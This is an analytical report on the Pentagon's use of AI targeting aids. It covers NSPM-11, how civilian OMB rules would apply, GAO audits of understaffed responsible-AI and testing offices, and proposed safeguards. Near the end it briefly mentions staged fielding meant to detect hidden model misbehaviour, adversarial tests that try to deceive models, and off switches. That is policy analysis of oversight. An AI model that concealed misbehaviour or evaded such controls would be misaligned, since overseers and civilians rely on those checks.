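There is little evidence from actual campaigns. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in American operations in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced it, with no sign that AI had reduced the harm. This undercuts confident claims that AI has already made strikes more humane. However, the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the finding does not show that Maven caused the increase.

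The two sides may also be measuring different things, one the rate of mistakes per strike and the other the total number of mistakes. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Suppose that AI halves the share of strikes that hit civilians by mistake, from 1% to 0.5%, while the number of strikes rises from 100 to 1,000. Each strike is safer, but the number of mistakes rises from one to five. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the additional strikes were necessary and shortened the war.

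To show that AI spares civilians, the Pentagon would need a record of every recommendation, including those that people rejected. Besides the details Kreps wants logged, each record should give the date of the newest image of the site, how long the reviewer spent and whether the review changed anything. After a strike, someone would have to work with outside groups such as Airwars to find out who had been there, and add that to the same record.

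Serious mistakes are rare, so comparing error rates with and without AI requires many cases. Researchers would need about 4,700 strikes planned with AI and as many planned without it to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with reasonable confidence. The Iran campaign was large enough, but Maven supported almost all of its strikes, so too few were planned without it for a comparison. The Pentagon could instead run an uplift study, in which teams with and without Maven assess old target files, ideally including the one on the Minab compound.

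## The June 2026 presidential memorandum and the civilian AI rules it draws on

On 5 June 2026, while investigators were still examining the Minab strike, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. He ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 and told officials to write a policy for AI in national security systems, broadly the government's systems for intelligence, weapons and commanding forces. The policy is meant to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. If it does, rules written with benefits offices and hospitals in mind could also govern software that helps choose targets.

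### What the memorandum requires

The White House sets out four "pillars". Adoption means giving staff the most advanced models "without delay". The target for the military to deploy new models within 30 days comes from Hegseth's January order, although some commentators have attributed it to the memorandum. Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customising or building systems where commercial ones are unsuitable. Assurance means testing systems and ensuring that no supplier can switch them off. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads answer for certain legal obligations.

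Under the assurance pillar, every system must have four properties:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment.
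- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it.

These are sensible requirements for a targeting aid. Robustness includes coping with decoys and bad weather, which most commercial benchmarks leave out. Controllability is more demanding than it looks because it requires monitoring outcomes, which an army cannot do if it never finds out who was in the buildings it struck. But the memorandum sets no thresholds, so an official could call a system reliable at 60% accuracy or at 99%.

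The accountability pillar lists obligations only on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The memorandum mentions civilians in war zones only in its introduction, which refers to precise operations that minimise harm to them. The law of war still protects these civilians, since the assurance pillar requires systems to comply with applicable law, but the memorandum adds no further protection.

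### Contracts and waivers

Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The rule also covers subcontractors. It is obviously aimed at suppliers that insist on use limits, such as Anthropic. Companies must also be unable to disable a system that troops depend on, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

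The ban on unapproved changes is a useful safety measure as well as a bargaining position, because it lets testers examine an update before troops rely on it. The termination clause could in principle improve safety too, since a company that kept delivering unreliable models would be acting against the assurance pillar, and officials could drop it for that. Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements, which would give the government a firmer basis for termination.

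An agency head can grant an exception of up to one year when the government needs a company that it would otherwise drop, such as for an urgent operation or testing. The agency head must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. These exceptions do not excuse anyone from safety checks, and the memorandum contains no detailed checks that would need a waiver.

### The September and October deadlines

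The details were due within months. By 3 September, officials had to issue the updated directive, the policy for national security systems and a classified annex. They also had to plan for more computing capacity, including a range for testing AI. By 3 October, they had to produce standard methods for testing AI, a strategy for managing its risks, a training curriculum and faster procurement procedures.

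In early December, it was still unclear which of these deadlines officials had met. Outsiders may never know whether they met the one for the annex, and White House officials will review the test methods and the risk strategy before any publication. The policy for national security systems matters most because it will determine whether civilian safeguards apply to military software at all.

The timetable has two weaknesses. The policy was due a month before the test methods it would presumably rely on. The methods were due on the same day as the procedures for buying models faster, so any delay in the methods would leave the military buying models quickly without an agreed way to test them.

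The risk strategy is also mainly about security. Its purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, rather than to check their accuracy. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and analysing malfunctions, but none of its public instructions uses the term.

One of the two bodies writing the policy, the Committee on National Security Systems, has a similar emphasis. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established the committee, which coordinates cyber defences and includes the chief information officers of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Nextgov's opinion piece *NSPM-12* (2026) welcomes the decision to handle AI and cybersecurity together, arguing that fast adoption without security designed for AI creates problems later. That is a good argument about attacks on a model,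 but it does not address a model that is wrong without having been attacked. The other body, the Office of Management and Budget, wrote the civilian rules and has broader experience of such failures.

### The civilian rules applied to a targeting aid

The civilian rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. They apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

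Software that nominates buildings for attack would fit this definition of high-impact AI well. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for an attack that could seriously injure people. But M-25-21 excludes national security systems, so it does not currently apply to such software. Extending it would cover decision-support systems, which mostly fall outside Directive 3000.09. A headquarters could still argue that the software was one of several inputs and not a principal basis, but it would have to make that argument in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

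High-impact AI must meet seven minimum practices. If an agency cannot meet them, it must stop using the system.

| Civilian practice | For a targeting aid |
|---|---|
| Test before use | Needs changing, to include an enemy who hides and deceives |
| Assess the impact, with an independent reviewer and a signed acceptance of risk | Carries over, if someone other than the commander who wants the targets signs |
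| Monitor performance in use | Needs changing, because errors seldom come to light by themselves |
| Train and assess operators | Carries over |
| Ensure human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Needs changing, to specify time and sources of information |
| Offer appeals | No equivalent before a strike |
| Take feedback from users and the public | Carries over for users, only partly for the public |

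Some of the civilian requirements would improve on current military practice. M-25-21 treats accepting an AI system's risk as separate from accrediting its security, so certifying AI like ordinary IT, as the Marine Corps does, would not be enough. It also requires an agency to compare the AI with the existing way of doing the job. For Maven, that means comparing it with human analysts or, for many images, with no analysis. The agency must also reassess a system after a significant modification.

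The testing rules need more work. An agency that cannot see inside a commercial model may query it and observe the answers, which is also possible on a classified network. It may instead give the vendor test data, which is much harder when the data is secret. M-25-21 lists deliberate manipulation as a source of risk but does not instruct testers to attack the system themselves. The Pentagon's 2024 test manual does, though not for generative AI, so a rule combining the two would be better than either alone.

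M-25-21 encourages agencies to have the risk accepted by an official who is accountable for the mission's outcome. That makes sense in a benefits office, where the same official will hear the complaints if the software fails. But in a targeting headquarters, that official would often be the person under the most pressure to produce targets. Commanders in that position reportedly set aside the warnings about old intelligence before Minab. The independent reviewer must record any concerns but cannot block the system.

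M-25-21 requires human oversight to be "suitable" for the use but sets no minimum time for a review. A military version could require a set number of minutes or, better, evidence from exercises that reviewers catch planted errors at the intended pace. M-25-21 also accounts for safety devices that must act before a person can approve them, and the same reasoning applies to missile defence. But a fail-safe is easier to design for a targeting aid, which can leave a doubtful building off the target list, than for a Patriot battery, where holding fire can also kill people.

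### What replaces an appeal

People in a building cannot appeal before a strike, so the nearest substitute for an appeal is an officer whose job is to argue against each doubtful target nomination. That officer would need information the software had not used, such as a recent image or a list of schools.

An agency also learns from appeals how often it is wrong. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and half of the people wrongly refused appeal. The office learns of 25 mistakes without looking for them. If an army makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 strikes, it may learn only of those that reach the news. Investigating 100 of the strikes, chosen at random, would uncover about five mistakes if investigators can establish the facts. That would give a rough but unbiased estimate of the error rate. Random investigations could replace this part of what appeals do, but they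 would require considerable staff.

Outside groups can also partly replace public feedback, which is impossible for a secret system. Aid organisations can tell a military headquarters where hospitals and schools are, and groups like Airwars can report who died.

### Waivers and pilots in wartime

A chief AI officer may waive any of the seven practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and renew it annually. The agency must also publish a summary where the law allows.

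In a civilian agency, having to show that a precaution impedes critical operations is a fairly high bar for a waiver. In a war, almost any delay to a targeting system impedes critical operations, so the same wording would permit far more waivers. The reporting deadline also allows too much time. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, American forces would have carried out about 10,000 strikes before the Pentagon had to tell anyone outside it about a waiver.

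M-25-21 also exempts small, short pilot projects if the chief AI officer certifies them. This exemption suits a chatbot tested on a few volunteers, but it would not suit a targeting aid tested in combat, where the people at risk cannot opt out. A military version of the exemption could allow pilot projects in exercises and on old target files but not in live strikes.

The Office of Management and Budget also exempts intelligence agencies from the seven practices. If officials copied that exemption into the new policy, the policy would not cover the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the outdated information about Minab.

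### The 2024 framework

The Biden administration had already adapted civilian rules to national security. National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which NSPM-11 replaced, called for national security rules as consistent as possible with the civilian rules of the time (White House (2024) text). The result was the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

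It kept most of the civilian practices, including realistic testing, operator training and monitoring, but required independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable". It kept appeals for federal employees affected by AI, but not for people whom the military might attack. It also added requirements suited to military work. Agencies had to counter automation bias, protect staff who reported unsafe uses, and refuse any system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its remaining risks.

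The framework also banned some uses outright and others unless agencies met certain conditions. Besides the nuclear rule, the most important ban for targeting barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, or to identify non-combatants, without rigorous testing and trained people overseeing the estimates. Other uses counted as high-impact, including classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their safety, so an American system like Lavender would have needed the full set of practices.

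Chief AI officers could waive the practices for up to a year at a time, on grounds about as broad as the civilian ones. But they had to inform the head of their department and the president's national security adviser within three days, instead of 30, and the Pentagon had to publish the number of waivers each year. The waivers did not cover the prohibited uses.

| Safeguard in 2024 | After 5 June 2026 |
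|---|---|
| Human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use | Congress's 2025 statement of policy survives, the presidential prohibition does not |
| Conditions on AI casualty estimates | No public replacement, though military doctrine still requires an estimate |
| Minimum practices for high-impact uses | Depends on the new policy |
| Reports on waivers and a yearly inventory of high-impact uses | Depends on the new policy |
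| Separate rules for autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 survives, with an update ordered |

Targeting software lost the most, because it has no directive of its own. Congress has filled a little of the gap. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Many speed up adoption, but one creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials whose tasks include developing policy on evaluating AI.

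Trump did not rescind the old framework until June, so it was apparently still in force during the Iran campaign. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon followed, waived or ignored it, so its record cannot show whether it worked or whether adapted civilian rules protect anyone in a fast war.

### One standard or several

The best argument for a common standard is that M-25-21 regulates how AI is used, unlike many other rules, which regulate products. Under a common standard, the same model could draft memos with few checks but would need all seven practices if someone used it to rank targets. A common standard would also save suppliers time, because they could reuse some of their evidence across agencies, and it would be clearer for staff who handle both office software and military systems.

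In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations), Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards rather than trading one for the other. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 weapons directive, sees "more continuity than change" from NSM-25 and welcomes the emphasis on a human chain of command. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) instead describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

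Horowitz is right that there is continuity in the stated principles. NSM-25 also called for faster approval of AI, and both presidents wanted humans to be responsible for its use. But there is little continuity in the details that would tell a headquarters what to do. Nguyen says the new approach brings testing in-house, whereas the Biden administration used a civilian standards body. For military uses, this is a smaller change than Nguyen's contrast suggests, because NSM-25 already left such testing to the agencies that would use the AI. Nguyen also expects independent evaluation, which the memorandum does not explicitly require.

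The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, mainly objects to the loss of detail. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays lip service to rights without telling agencies how to protect them. It also objects that the text refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections cover many non-citizens. The first complaint would be much weaker if the new policy contained something like the 2024 practices, but the second would remain. Neither M-25-21 nor a privacy law does much to protect a family living beside a military base in another country.

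A common standard is therefore a reasonable starting point, particularly for assessment, training and records. The difficult questions need answers specific to the military, including how often a targeting aid may be wrong, how long a reviewer needs, what counts as an emergency and who investigates afterwards. If officials leave those answers to each headquarters, military rules "consistent" with civilian ones will require the same forms but provide much weaker protection.

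Even a good policy depends on the people applying it. Horowitz doubts that everyone will trust this White House to implement a policy of responsible AI, and Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main assurance and accountability measures into law. That would matter a great deal inside the Pentagon, where the Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute.

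## What auditors found in the Pentagon's testing and responsible-AI offices

Safety rules, even those that nobody can waive, protect people only if someone carries them out. In 2026 the congressional auditor GAO found staff shortages at two Pentagon offices that are supposed to carry out such rules. One promotes "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, and the other oversees operational testing.

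### Six tenets and a memo

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set out the basis of responsible AI in a memo in May 2021. Edwards (2022), in *Pentagon Launches Strategy for Responsible AI Implementation*, lists its six tenets, which in plain terms are:

- **Governance:** each part of the Pentagon has people and procedures for overseeing AI.
- **Warfighter trust:** troops receive training, and testers verify systems and monitor them in use.
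- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** officials manage risks throughout development, purchase and use.
- **Requirements validation:** the formal requirements for a system include responsible-AI requirements.
- **Ecosystem:** the Pentagon works with allies, companies and universities on shared norms.
- **Workforce:** the Pentagon recruits and trains people who understand responsible AI.

Requirements validation may matter most, because contractors build what the requirements specify. If the requirements for a targeting aid cover speed but not error rate, the contractor has little reason to measure errors.

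The tenets apply to every kind of military AI, but they are not binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told Eisner. She said the Pentagon had signalled that staff should follow it. A project can neglect the tenets without anyone's permission, so the Barrier Removal Board has nothing to waive.

Hegseth also redefined responsible AI. His January 2026 strategy specified that it uses models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to GAO's October audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. A vendor can meet that condition by signing a contract, without testing anything.

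### Unfinished tasks and empty posts

In 2022 the Pentagon turned the tenets into a plan with 64 tasks, such as developing tools and processes for each stage of an AI project. In April 2026, just under four years later, it had completed 35 and still had 29 to do. At that rate it would finish in mid-2029. The count is crude because it gives every task the same weight. One of the first tasks the Pentagon completed was naming someone in each organisation to lead the work, which is much easier than building a monitoring system.

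The Responsible AI Division, part of the Pentagon's AI office, had ten authorised posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by then, or 126 for each member of the division, compared with about 38 each if every post had been filled. The division writes guidance and does not have to review every project, but officials in GAO's survey said that more access to expertise like the division's would help them.

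The reorganisation had also put the AI office, which previously reported to the deputy secretary, under Emil Michael. The people promoting responsible AI therefore work for the official who set up the Barrier Removal Board.

A council that coordinates responsible AI across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four organisations told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had during those months. For instance, Air Force officials trying to set up their own oversight had trouble finding out what others did, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets.

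The lapse began before Hegseth took office, so his push for speed did not start it. The AI office had put its time into other work, including guidance on generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Some of this probably helped safety, but doing this work left nobody to coordinate the projects already under way.

### What ten answers can show

GAO also surveyed ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the full breakdown of the answers.

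| Subject | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements aligned with the tenets | 4 said that none were |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |

Six officials had identified risks, which is better news than it sounds because finding risks is part of the job. Four had found none, which is more worrying unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, which might also explain why three officials did not know about monitoring. But engineers can add monitoring most easily while they are still designing a system, so it helps for officials to know about it early.

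GAO did not pick the ten projects at random and warned that they cannot represent the whole Pentagon. Even in a random sample, finding that four of ten projects had no requirements aligned with the tenets would be consistent with anything from 12% to 74% of all projects having none, or between about 45 and 280 of the 378. Because the sample was not random, even that wide range is unreliable. Each answer also depends on what one official knew and was willing to tell an auditor.

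The survey is good evidence that these gaps exist, but not of how common they are. Four exceptions among ten projects would be surprising if the tenets had been binding and well enforced. The survey cannot show the effects of Hegseth's January order because officials answered it earlier, between June and August 2025.

Two of the responses describe problems that are particularly hard to solve in military work. The Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force reported that it could not see enough of the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models.

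GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both by e-mail. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the audit came out. GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staff and collaboration were still open in May, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the Pentagon will follow through. GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on those earlier recommendations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had also found that the Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, because its policies did not require it to. An office that buys a faulty model may therefore have no way to warn the next buyer.

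### Why Congress wanted independent testers

The second office is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an Army anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed in tests. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

The armed services run most operational tests themselves, on weapons they have usually spent years trying to buy. The Pentagon's testing office checks whether the tests are realistic and judges the results itself. By law its director reports directly to the defense secretary and to Congress, so a general in charge of a programme cannot keep bad news within his own service. But the office cannot make a service fix a fault. It already existed when the Army's tests showed that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and the Army fielded the system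 anyway.

The office also wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI. Five months later, Hegseth ordered the office to cut most of its staff. It had not yet extended the manual to generative AI.

### The order of May 2025

Hegseth's order cut the office's 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, leaving those, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, so the loss of staff was somewhat smaller than the cut in posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Contractor support was to end within seven days. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

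In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth justified the change by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The complaint about duplication is plausible, since the services have their own testers. But an independent check is meant to duplicate some work, just as a company pays outside auditors to review accounts its own staff prepared.

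The savings are harder to assess. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers asked what analysis the $300 million figure was based on, and wrote that the Pentagon had still not justified the reorganisation. The savings would also be smaller if the services later had to fix faults that the office would have found before they bought a weapon in large numbers.

Hegseth gave a broader reason in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. This makes sense for decisions like ordering parts before a design is final, which risks money to get equipment to troops sooner. It is a weak argument for cutting operational testing, which mainly reduces operational risk. Less testing may get a weapon to troops sooner, but it also raises the risk that the weapon will fail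 them in combat.

### What the cuts did

The June audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff who follow individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

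The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. According to Senator Warren's office, one of the programmes removed was the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters.

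The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. Before the order, the office had about 2.5 programmes for each civilian. With 30 civilians and 173 programmes it would have had 5.8, and with 45 people it would have 3.8. These averages include administrative staff, so the people doing the oversight each have more programmes than that.

Two of the losses bear directly on AI. Defense News reports that the office closed its directorate for policy and emerging technologies, the likely place for work on testing generative AI. Staff also described gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and deception an enemy would use against a drone's sensors. The office protected some capacity, however, and new units for cyber and space grew faster than most others.

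The testing office oversees few fast-track programmes. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of about 110 efforts on the Pentagon's main fast-track route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. Its staff feared that the services would use the route to avoid testing. A commercial language model can receive even less scrutiny, because the military can buy access to one without starting a weapons programme.

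GAO did not find a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught. Much of its evidence about the effects comes from the remaining staff, who know the work best but have an interest in getting their colleagues back. The audit covers weapons in general, so it does not show how many AI systems went untested. It does establish that fewer independent people were looking for faults, and an audit a year later is unlikely to reveal faults that nobody looked for.

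The Pentagon gave only technical comments on the draft. GAO made no formal recommendations but raised questions for Congress, including whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes. Congress had also asked the office for its own report on the effects of the cuts, and that report was overdue in May. Warren and her colleagues wrote that by the end of July the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. POGO, a watchdog group, has archived copies. The reports were one of the few public records of the problems military tests had found, so their removal makes it harder to judge whether testing works.

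Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, the office's last two directors before the cuts, accept that the old way of buying weapons is too slow. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they recommend testing each software change as engineers make it and letting units try updates they can reverse. They expect automation to help but warn against removing experienced testers before automated tools are reliable. They are defending an office they used to run, but for AI models that change every few months, their proposal would work much better than one large trial at the end.

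### Inadequate or untried

These audits give more direct evidence that the Pentagon has never properly tried general precautions than that such precautions are too weak for military AI. The responsible-AI programme had nearly half its tasks unfinished and most of its posts empty, so its failures show little about how well it would work if the Pentagon completed it. A supporter of general precautions could reasonably ask for seven more staff before asking for new rules.

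However, a precaution that is easy to neglect has a design weakness. The tenets take time to follow, and officials face no penalty for ignoring them. There was less pressure to move quickly when the council stopped meeting, more than a year before the January order. Filling the seven posts would help, but the new staff would still have only a memo to enforce.

More staff would also not fix everything that the ten officials described.

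| Problem | What would fix it |
|---|---|
| Officials unsure about monitoring | Staff and clear instructions |
| Requirements that ignore the tenets | A binding rule, with someone able to reject the requirements |
| No tools on classified systems | Engineering work and security approval |
| Models that companies will not open up | Contract terms, or tests that need no access to the inside of the model |

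The last two problems are evidence that civilian methods need changing for military use, but the changes are fairly modest, and none requires a separate rule for each kind of weapon.

Controls written for military use have had similar problems. Operational testing is designed for combat, but the Pentagon cut the office that oversees it by more than two-thirds. Replacing general precautions with specialised ones would not solve the problem if the department could leave the posts responsible for them empty.

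Legal requirements gave the testing office some protection. Hegseth aimed his order at functions that no statute required, and the office survived with its legal duties intact. Congress later required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out those duties. The responsible-AI council had no such protection and could stop meeting. But the testing office's formal mandate does not extend to the fast-track route, so its legal protection does not apply there.

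To find out whether general precautions are adequate, the Pentagon would have to apply them fully somewhere. It could choose a few projects, including at least one targeting aid, give them the staff and monitoring that the tenets call for, and have independent testers record which errors still get through and whether anyone skipped a step.

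## Additional safeguards proposed to Congress and the Pentagon

Most of the safeguards proposed in 2026 would give the Pentagon evidence about a model before troops rely on it. Their supporters mostly accept the push for speed. They would shorten approvals that show little about whether a model works, and spend some of the time saved on tests.

### A faster security check and a separate capability test

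A model that recommends buildings to attack could pass its security accreditation and still mistake a clinic for a command post. Another might identify command posts reliably but fail because its maker built it on insecure software.

Kane and Chaudhry would still require every model to pass a capability evaluation before deployment, with no waivers, but they would make provisional accreditation the norm. A model would go onto the network after a short review, and security staff would keep monitoring it. Under its Software Fast Track programme, the Pentagon already treats continuous monitoring as better protection for fast-changing software than a single inspection.

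Provisional accreditation could save months. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, puts the usual wait for accreditation at three to six months or longer. The Army needs a separate assessment for each setting, so approval for an office network does not cover a disconnected computer in the field. Accrediting a platform such as GenAI.mil once, and then adding models to it, would avoid some of this repetition. However, an intruder could exploit a flaw that a longer review would have found, so a provisionally accredited model should start with very little access.

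The capability test has to cover the task the model will do. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models answered between 27% and 85% of short factual questions falsely and, when asked about things that do not exist, invented answers up to 94% of the time. Because these rates vary so widely, a model's success in one office is poor evidence that it will succeed in another.

Officials who share Hegseth's priorities could object that no test should keep a useful tool from troops in an emergency. One way to address this is to limit what the tool is used for instead of waiving the test. For example, an untested model could suggest which images analysts should look at first, while the analysts still chose the targets.

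The gate would also need to be written into law so that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Congress has already legislated for continuous authorisation and for the services to accept one another's security approvals, but it had not done the same for capability evaluation when Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August.

### Independent test centres

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund test centres at universities and federally funded research centres to reduce the Pentagon's reliance on vendors. They suggest building on MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations. Testers would compare each model with human analysts on classified data, try to deceive it, test human review at combat pace, and repeat the tests for every new version.

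The Federation of American Scientists memo would put the Pentagon's AI office in charge instead, with another $10 million and a shared repository of results. The $10 million is about a thirtieth of what Hegseth expected to save each year by cutting the operational testing office. An in-house team would know more about operations, but a hurried official could overrule it more easily. The two research centres are not fully independent either, since the Pentagon sponsors both. Kane and Chaudhry would have part of the work done outside the Pentagon and require reports on the results, which would make unwelcome findings harder to suppress.

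Shared centres could also prevent duplicate testing. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force program that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not even be required to read the Air Force's evidence.

*The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) proposes saving time by letting validated results from development tests count towards operational testing. It also favours digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a system and its surroundings. But it warns that an inaccurate simulation produces overly optimistic results and that simulation cannot fully replace live trials.

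Testing a new version might take days once a centre is running, but setting up the centre would take much longer. A security clearance takes most of a year, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and Pentagon computing facilities need six to 18 months for accreditation, or over two years for complex or classified systems. A new centre that Congress funded in early 2027 might therefore not start testing until 2028 or later, which is a good reason to start with existing laboratories.

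Congress has already ordered the Pentagon to set up a national security AI institute at a university, but for training and basic research rather than regular testing.

### Controls graded by consequence

Courtney proposes a joint certification board with three levels of scrutiny, depending on what a model is for.

| Use | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Chatbots, document summaries | Automated, within 72 hours |
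| Mission support | Intelligence analysis, logistics | 15-day review of another service's certification |
| Safety-critical | Targeting, autonomous weapons | Full case under the 2024 test manual, with no fixed time |

Approving office tools quickly would give testers more time to examine dangerous uses. The middle level, which includes intelligence analysis, is the weak point. A program that summarises what a building is used for would fall into this level, but the strike on the school in Minab reportedly began with outdated intelligence about a building's use. It would be safer to grade a model by the most serious decision its output feeds into, and to grade it again when its use changes.

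The top level also relies on a manual that, as issued, does not cover generative AI. Extending the manual to cover it would largely achieve another of Courtney's aims, which is to require that testing include deliberate attacks on a model.

Courtney expects the services to resist, and doubts that Navy testers would accept a model certified by the Army. To reassure the services, he would return certification to them if the board missed its own deadlines during its first 18 months. This would give the board a reason to work quickly, but it would also tempt the board to pass weak models on time, and a service that wanted its authority back would have little reason to help. Courtney does not estimate the board's cost.

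### Staged fielding and a way to switch off

Some faults appear only in real use. Apollo Research proposed expanding access in stages to detect hidden misbehaviour, and this would also catch ordinary errors. Each stage usually adds a delay of a few weeks, during which most units go without the new version.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would require ways to intervene in or terminate a system, and fail-safes that let people take manual control, Liang reports. Even a working off switch can be useless if nobody can do the job without the software. An Army targeting cell that relies on AI to work with far fewer people could not keep up its pace by hand, so commanders might leave a faulty model running rather than stop. A realistic drill would therefore require staff to carry on after the model is switched off, either with an older version or with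 fewer targets.

Courtney also wants automatic monitoring for "drift", a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, with joint reviews every quarter. Monitoring takes little time, but in targeting it can work only if someone later finds out which nominations were wrong.

### Incident reporting

The incident repository in the Senate draft would let one unit learn from another's mistakes, which is especially useful when many offices share one model. Near misses are particularly valuable to record because they happen more often than disasters. Before 2003, reports of the Patriot missile system's close calls were only anecdotal.

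Civil aviation has a useful model. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A soldier will be more willing to report a mistaken nomination if the report, which might take half an hour to file, goes to someone outside the chain of command.

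The need for secrecy is a reasonable objection to the repository, since an enemy would gain a great deal from a list of every fault in American targeting software. The Pentagon could keep the full repository classified and give vendors only what they need to fix a fault. The public would still be unable to judge how common the failures are, so Congress might ask the Pentagon to publish yearly totals by type.

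### How a model update could pass through the gates

Suppose a targeting cell uses version 4 of a model that nominates buildings for attack, and the vendor releases version 5. The figures are invented, except for the 15-day accreditation, which matches Courtney's middle level. The testers work on an isolated classified network, so they can start on the same day as the security office.

| Step | Days | Result for version 5 |
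|---|---|---|
| Provisional accreditation | 1–15 | Passes, with limited access |
| Accuracy test on past cases | 1–7 | Passes |
| Deliberate attacks | 1–7 | Fails |
| Repair, then repeat both tests | 8–15 | Passes |
| Exercise with the cell's staff | 16–20 | Passes at five minutes per target, fails at 90 seconds |
| Trial alongside version 4 | 21–30 | Passes |

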